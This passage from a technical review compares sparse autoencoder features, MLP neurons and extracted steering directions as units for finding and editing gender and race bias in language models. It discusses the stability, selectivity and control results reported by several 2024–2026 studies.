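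In one study, researchers stitched features between eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and between two for Gemma-2-2B. The larger SAEs contained some features with close counterparts in the smaller ones and some without. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smallest SAE has a similarity of about 0.3. A small SAE can therefore lack a feature for something the model represents, so failing to find a gender feature in one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent gender.

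The second method, a meta-SAE, is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It described 49,152 GPT-2 features using 2,304 simpler directions, combining about four for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with "E", among others. When Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. But the simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the features are only partly combinations of simpler ones.

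The sparsity penalty explains why large dictionaries contain compound features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of which are active at a time, or with nine features such as "blue square", only one of which is active at a time. The second option is sparser, so training will tend to produce it when the dictionary has room, even though it contains no new information.

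If "nurse" and "she" often occur together in the training text, a wide dictionary may contain a feature for female nurses. Researchers could mistake this feature for a single representation of the stereotype, although the model might represent occupation and gender separately and combine them only when it predicts the pronoun. An experimenter could test this by separately ablating the "female" and "nurse" features of a narrower dictionary and checking whether the effects on the bias gap differ.

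Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise trying several widths and using the one that suits the task. This is sensible for building a tool but risky for a causal claim, because a researcher who tries five widths and reports the one where a single feature does best has partly selected the result.

### Training the same SAE twice

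Dictionaries of the same width can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They used an algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs one to one, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when compared by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

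SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, but only 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Adding more seeds increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one still had no match in any of the other eight.

The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the older kind of sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number k of the highest-scoring features on each token and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred.

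A feature without a match in another SAE can still be meaningful. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and concerned fragments of foreign words. When a match is missing, the second SAE may still hold the information, spread over several features. In the invented model, the three successors of F might all fall short of 0.7 and still together remove the same 0.5. A test of F should therefore compare effects on the bias gap as well as directions.

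The most frequently active features tended to recur in every SAE, although some did not. If this holds for gender, a feature for "she" is more likely to recur in an SAE trained with a new seed than a feature for a rarer stereotype.

Paulo and Belrose also report, citing Google DeepMind's interpretability team, that all the SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Finding F again in another Gemma Scope dictionary therefore shows that it survives a change of width or sparsity, but not that it would survive a change of seed.

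The features an SAE learns can also depend on its training text. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an SAE trained on text where gender and profession go together. It might learn a feature that links the two, and an intervention on that feature might fail on text where the link does not hold. In a similar example, all the doctors in some text are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads a translation model to choose a masculine word could then be responding to either gender or profession, and no sentence from that text would show which. Only a response to profession would be evidence of bias. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims meant for debugging a model need a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and that many current claims do not meet these requirements.

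### What happens to later features

Researchers often explain how a feature works by listing the features it influences in the next layer, but that list can be unstable even when the dictionary stays the same. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Each pair covers two neighbouring layers, and each SAE keeps 16 or 32 of 32,768 features on each token. Li set one active feature in the earlier layer to zero, let the model compute the next layer, and checked whether the later SAE still selected the same features.

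Removing the feature changed the selected set in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair. Weakening it by a tenth changed the set in 19–25% of cases.

A change of selection means that at least one feature entered or left. This can change activations substantially because TopK gives a feature that scores just below the cutoff an activation of zero. If the score rises slightly, the activation jumps to about the level of the cutoff. When an ablation altered the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of SAEs where activations grow smoothly from zero, 69% of ablations also moved some feature across zero, but those features accounted for only 5% of the change.

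Suppose an experimenter ablates F, and a second gender feature appears in the next layer. That feature may already have been present just below the cutoff before the ablation, so its appearance doesn't show that the model activated a backup.

Li also found a reason not to overstate the importance of these jumps. An attribution graph normally keeps the original selection of features when predicting the effect of an ablation. For the main pair of SAEs, updating the selection cut the median error in predictions about later features from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li fed these improved predictions back into the model, they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs less accurately than predictions made with the original selection. When decoded into the model's state, the features that entered and left amounted to a larger change than the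 model itself made.

So part of the upheaval exists only in the SAE's description. This doesn't affect the bias gap after ablation, since measuring the gap does not involve the later SAE. An account of the route from F to the pronoun is much more vulnerable. The same effect may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. When Li transferred a graph from one seed to another, much of what the graph lost involved features just below the cutoff.

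### A race direction without a race feature

A study of lending, which concerns race rather than gender, shows how much the results from steering and SAE features can differ. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-typical names and 27.3% of those with White-typical names, a difference well within chance.

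They then subtracted the model's average state for White-associated names from its average state for Black-associated names at each layer to get a race direction for steering. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names. Adding the race direction at high strength in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. Subtracting it from denied applications with Black-associated names changed few decisions. Directions computed from names of the same race had much less effect, so the result does not come from just any difference between names.

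Next they looked for the responsible features, using SAEs with about 16,000 features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They estimated how much each feature's activation depended on the race associated with the name, controlling for credit score, income and the other details. None of the features with the strongest dependence was recognisably related to race.

Tripathy and Buckmann offer two explanations. The information may be distributed over many features, so that no single one stands out, or SAEs of this width may be too small to have a feature for it. A wider SAE would help only if the second explanation is right.

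A third possibility is that the information lies in the reconstruction error. The difference between the two groups was only about 1% of the size of the model's state, and an SAE can lose something that small and still reconstruct the state well. One could check this by splitting the average difference into the part the SAE reconstructs and the part it misses, then steering with each.

The steering was also very strong. The highest setting multiplied the natural difference by 40, which adds a vector about 40% as long as the state itself. The experiment shows that steering the model's representation of race can change these decisions, but the unsteered model did not discriminate, so there was no biased output for a race feature to explain. The methodological lesson for gender is that a model may have a usable gender direction even if the dictionary has no visible gender feature.

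### When one feature is enough

However, some evidence suggests that a single feature can steer a model better than a large set. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied cases where a model sticks to what it learned in training even though a document in the prompt contradicts it. The usual remedy is to steer with a large set of features whose activations correlate with following the document. Zhang and colleagues tested these features one at a time on 200 examples with Gemma-2-9B. In layers 30 and 31, a few features, each used alone, corrected more answers than the whole set did.

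In layer 30, the most useful feature ranked fairly low by correlation, so a method that selects every feature down to that rank also includes many weaker ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues think these weaker features interfere with the good ones. Steering with few features also requires greater strength, as they note, so some of the advantage could come from the stronger steering.

Even here, a single feature was not the best unit to steer. The paper's own method steers each candidate feature, records which other features become more active, and keeps those that respond to many candidates. For Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features across several layers, and steering with all eight worked better than steering with any one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the single features lost much of their effect on a second dataset.

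These results are about editing a model's behavior, and a feature does not have to be canonical to be useful for that. Subtracting fᵢ(x)vᵢ from a model's state has the same effect on the pronoun whether or not another SAE would have found feature i. A developer can keep one dictionary, test an edit made with it, and use the edit for as long as the model stays the same. But disagreement between dictionaries undermines the further claim that the model itself contains this feature and uses it to compute the bias.

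### Groups and subspaces

If single features are too fragile, a group of them could be used instead. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives a reason to expect this to help. It considers possible dictionaries for a task in which the model must track people's names. If a dictionary splits one name among several features, their sum may point in the same direction as a vector derived from labelled examples, even if no single feature does.

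*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as the inputs on which every feature in a group is active. A single standard feature divides the space of states with one flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates all the examples from everything else. A group of features can enclose a region with many flat sides, but this also fails if a counterexample lies between the examples. If the state for "sister" lay between those for "nurse" and "receptionist", no such group could include both occupations and exclude "sister".

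This definition works for features that narrow one another's meaning, but not for the features that replace a split or sharded one, because those are active on different inputs and may never be active together. A group of these should count as present when any member is active, and the experimenter has to ablate them all.

A subspace goes further and drops the division into features altogether. If the columns of V are the decoder directions of the group, one can remove everything that the state h contains along them:

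new h = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh

The edit depends only on the subspace that the directions span. Two dictionaries that divide this subspace differently would give the same edit, so splitting and sharding within the subspace do not change it.

The drawback is that the projection acts on every token, while ablating a feature changes nothing on tokens where that feature is inactive. The projection also removes part of any unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with the subspace. The subspace also has no single set of passages that a person could read to judge what it represents.

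Larger groups of features are also more likely to match a concept by chance. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, and some of them will fit any small set of occupations by luck. Ablating a large enough group will remove any bias, but it will also remove much else, as the twenty-feature ablation of the invented model suggested. To test a claim about a group, researchers therefore have to compare it with other groups of the same size and activity, on occupations they did not use to choose it.

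## Neurons and features under equal conditions

A feature that depends on its dictionary could still be a better unit than a neuron if it isolated the bias more cleanly or were easier to understand. Testing this requires comparing neurons and features under the same conditions, but in most published comparisons at least one condition differs.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The comparison should use the same model and task for neurons and features. The GKnow neuron ablations and the feature ablations in Gemma-2-9B differed in both. The choice of task matters because SAEs represent recurring words such as "she" well, which gives features an advantage on tasks that depend on them. A task with a faint signal favours neurons, since the SAE may lose the signal in its error term.

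The *number of units* is harder to equalise. Using equal numbers of neurons and features may favour features, as in SHIFT's neuron baseline, while using equal percentages favours whichever kind has more units. Testing a range of numbers is therefore safer.

Zeroing equal numbers of neurons and features can still change the model's state by different amounts. A feature of the residual stream can represent what many earlier layers have added, while a neuron contributes only to the output of its own MLP block. Zeroing a feature may therefore change the state more, and the feature will look more important partly for that reason.

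The selection method can determine whether neurons or features do better. If an experimenter picks features by their estimated effect on the output and neurons by how active they are, the features will probably do better, and the reverse choice would favour neurons. Even among neurons, Gamboa and colleagues' two selection scores led to very different results in Llama.

Finally, the treatment of the *SAE's error term* affects the comparison. Discarding it makes features look stronger. Suppose that in the invented model, replacing the state with the SAE's reconstruction lowers the bias gap from 2.8 to 2.4 before any feature is ablated. If ablating F as well lowers it to 1.9, F might seem to account for the whole drop of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Keeping the error term at its original value can make features look weaker, because ablating them leaves any bias in the error term intact. Counting the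 error term as one more unit also makes features look stronger, because that unit is a whole vector with perhaps thousands of coordinates.

### Circuits traced through neurons

Marks and colleagues found that feature circuits for verb agreement in Pythia needed far fewer units than neuron circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and found that neurons can match features.

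Arora and colleagues used the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues. In one, the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". Each prompt is paired with a version in which the subject changes between singular and plural. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to select the units with the highest attribution and 40 other pairs to test them. A circuit here is the set of selected units, and a neuron counts as a separate unit at each token.

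Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form, and let m₀ be its value when every unit is set to its average. The two measures of a circuit are

faithfulness = (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Completeness, despite its name, should be close to 0, meaning that little of the preference remains without the circuit. If m were 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness would be (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9.

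Two changes removed the advantage of features. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden-layer activations instead, and their circuits became about 100 times smaller. This is probably because a neuron adds its whole column of W₂ to the output, which spreads its contribution over thousands of coordinates, so preserving that contribution can mean keeping most of them. The output space also has no privileged basis.

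With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits. The second change was to score units by relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. RelP multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two prompts by a gradient, which it computes by treating the attention weights, the normalising factors and part of each MLP's non-linear function as constants. This reduces the MLP to a product of two linear functions of its input. For such a product, the input times the gradient equals twice the output, so RelP halves the gradient there to avoid doubling the attributions.

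With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with features. Circuits in the experiment could also include the SAE's error terms as single units, so the error terms cannot explain why neurons did so well. The choice of score may explain part of the neurons' performance, because RelP helped neurons more than it helped features. It improved the results slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for those on the residual stream. Neurons were competitive with features in two Gemma 2 models tested with integrated gradients.

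A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. For example, one important neuron in the "has" and "have" circuit has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". In a separate test on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They also excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset, much like the general neurons in Llama-7B.

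In the same test, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions.

The verb agreement result weakens the argument that features must be better because neuron circuits are too large, and it gives studies of bias a stronger baseline. It does not show that neurons would isolate a gender stereotype as well as features do, because verb agreement has a correct answer and its circuit does not have to separate a stereotype from a fact.

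### Features and factual recall

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for features. It compares neurons and features on factual recall in Gemma-2 2B and 9B by ablating selected units and measuring the fraction by which the probability of the correct answer fell.

Ablating features of the residual stream after the MLP removed about 85% of the probability, roughly 1.9 times as much as ablating neurons. Chen and colleagues ablated units one after another, starting with the most active. The first residual-stream feature removed about 60% of the probability, around three times as much as the first neuron.

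The features were also easier to understand. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to predict each unit's activations and scored interpretability by how closely the predictions correlated with the real activations. Features averaged about 0.6, around four times the average for neurons. The most active features each scored about 0.7, while the most active neurons scored below 0.4.

A further test examined whether neurons and features respond only to facts that express their associated relations. It used five relations and sets of 2,591 facts, in which the share expressing those relations rose from 0% to 100%. The associated features became steadily more active as the share rose, while the neurons were already active at 0% and changed little. Part of this difference arises because these SAEs set weak activations to exactly zero and an MLP does not.

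The ablation results are harder to interpret because the conditions for neurons and features were unequal. Chen and colleagues set neurons to zero directly, but to ablate a feature they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction without that feature. As described, this also discards the error term, so some of the loss may come from poor reconstruction. They also chose features by their activation but neurons by a method designed to locate factual knowledge.

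The neurons and features also came from different places in the model, although this seems to matter less. Features of the MLP's own activations, which are a closer match for neurons, still removed about 77% of the probability, compared with about 45% for neurons.

The advantage in readability is consistent with the ratings that Marks and colleagues collected for the nurse-and-professor classifier, so it probably extends to gender. The larger effect of ablation is less relevant. Removing a fact succeeds when the correct answer becomes improbable, but an edit that made "she" improbable after both "nurse" and "sister" would fail as a correction of bias. Chen and colleagues report that their feature-based method erased private information more successfully than neuron-based methods and did less damage to general abilities. However, separating one person's data from unrelated knowledge may be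 easier than separating a stereotype from similar facts about gender.

### Do the same units recur across examples?

A unit that causes a stereotype should matter for many occupations and matter less for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both properties on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, but none of the tasks concerns gender.

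For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They then computed

reuse = average share of an example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

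In five models, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks had a median reuse of 88.6% but an average specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points. The same blocks appeared in nearly every circuit, so removing one task's circuit did about as much damage as removing another's. Neuron circuits had a median reuse of 3.9% and a gap of 29.4 points. These figures are for circuits found with a version of integrated gradients. RelP gave the same overall pattern but largely different units, and the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

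Li and Subramani tested whether features combine high reuse with high specificity in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs on the residual stream after each layer. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On the other five tasks, the averages work out to about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons. The specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Dictionaries with four times as many features did not raise reuse on the three tasks tested.

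The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. The selection rule accounts for much of this difference, which seems to contradict Arora and colleagues. For each example, Li and Subramani took 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000, but only 10% of the features with a non-zero score, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The result shows that 226 features can be as important to a task as 2,242 neurons, but not that the best 226 neurons would have done worse.

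They may have put features at a disadvantage by keeping the error term at its original value during ablation. The error term contained between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer, and the feature ablations could not remove the information in it. Chen and colleagues' method is biased in favor of features, which may help explain why features had a clear advantage in one study and almost none in the other.

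In one task, the model had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples. Similarly, in tests with occupations, a feature that recurs across "The nurse said that" and "The secretary said that" might represent the template, while different features link each occupation to "she". Experimenters should therefore check each occupation separately to see whether the same unit matters.

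### A direction extracted for gender

Reducing a bias may not require identifying individual neurons or features. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted a single direction for gender from each of eight chat and instruction-tuned models.

They asked each model to name the gender indicated by a sentence, and calculated

s = p(female words) − p(male words)

from its next-word probabilities. A prompt counted as female if s was above 0.05, male if it was below −0.05, and neutral otherwise, so nobody had to label the prompts. At each layer, Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the average neutral state from the model's states at the last token. They then averaged the female prompts' states, giving more weight to those with a larger s, and did the same for the male prompts. After scaling both averages to length one, they took the difference as the direction v.

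To choose a layer, they used separate prompts and looked for the direction whose sign best matched the sign of s. The edit then changes the state h at that layer, on every token:

new h = h + λ · [(h · v) / (v · v)] · v

Setting λ = −1 removes the state's component along v, like the subspace projection described earlier but for one direction. Setting λ = −2 reverses that component. Unlike steering by a fixed amount, this edit changes strongly gendered states more than neutral ones.

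Cyberey and colleagues use the root mean square of s as a bias score. The table gives this score before and after the edit with λ = −1. The comparison method takes the plain difference between the average female and male states.

| Model | Before | After, plain difference | After, weighted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
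| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Editing the weighted direction removed 41% to 97% of the score. These reductions are large for an edit to one direction at one layer, but the score combines factual and stereotypical gender. Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicit gender words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. Most sentences in the other half state the gender, so a large s is correct for them.

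Mistral NeMo's score of 0.02 suggests that the edit erased both kinds. If the root mean square is 0.02 over all the sentences, it can be no more than about 0.03 over any half of them. The edited model must therefore have had almost no preference between female and male words, even when the sentence contained such a word. In the invented model, an edit like this might bring both the bias gap of 2.8 and the factual gap of 8.0 close to zero.

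The direction also worked on other tasks after some adjustment. On pronoun questions involving occupations, its projections in Qwen 1.8B had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's bias. But most projections were positive, even for prompts where the model favoured "he", so the edit did not correct those prompts enough. First subtracting the average state of a third of the new examples and raising the strength to λ = −1.5 brought more scores close to zero. In another test, the model predicted a named person's job. After a similar adjustment, the edit narrowed the gap between female and male names for most of the job titles where it was largest.

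This is good evidence that controlling gendered output does not require finding a special neuron or feature. It is weaker evidence about how the model produces the bias. Cyberey and colleagues chose the direction because it tracks the model's answers, and the best layers were late, such as layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The edit may mostly cancel a result already computed in earlier layers.

A single gender direction also has no separate parts to inspect, so a person has to remove all of it, whereas SHIFT lets them remove a feature for "she" and keep one for "nurse". Extracting the direction from neutral sentences about female- and male-stereotyped occupations might make it more selective, though it could still overlap with the representation of factual gender.

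### The three units side by side

None of these studies tests all three units on the same gender prompts in the same model, so the table does not rank the units. An asterisk marks a cell for which none of the studies ran a gender experiment.

| | MLP neurons | SAE features | Extracted gender direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No extra network; scoring can take one backward pass per prompt | Requires a trained SAE, though published ones exist for some models | No extra network; about 1,600 gendered prompts, plus neutral ones |
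| Readability | Usually low; many respond to unrelated things | Higher, although labels can mislead | No separate parts to read |
| Selectivity | Poor in Llama 3.1 8B, where factual gender weakened along with the stereotype | Better in Gemma-2-9B, but most effects were small | No separate test of factual gender*; the scores suggest that it is low |
| Stability | Gender neurons move between layers when the score changes | Many features do not recur with a new seed or dictionary width* | Similar results with different thresholds for s; needs adjustment on new tasks |
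| Control | Editing 18 neurons removed 36% of one bias measure in Llama-7B | Ablating sets of features raised accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences from 69.6% to 79.6% in Gemma-2-9B | Removed 41–97% of a score that includes factual gender |
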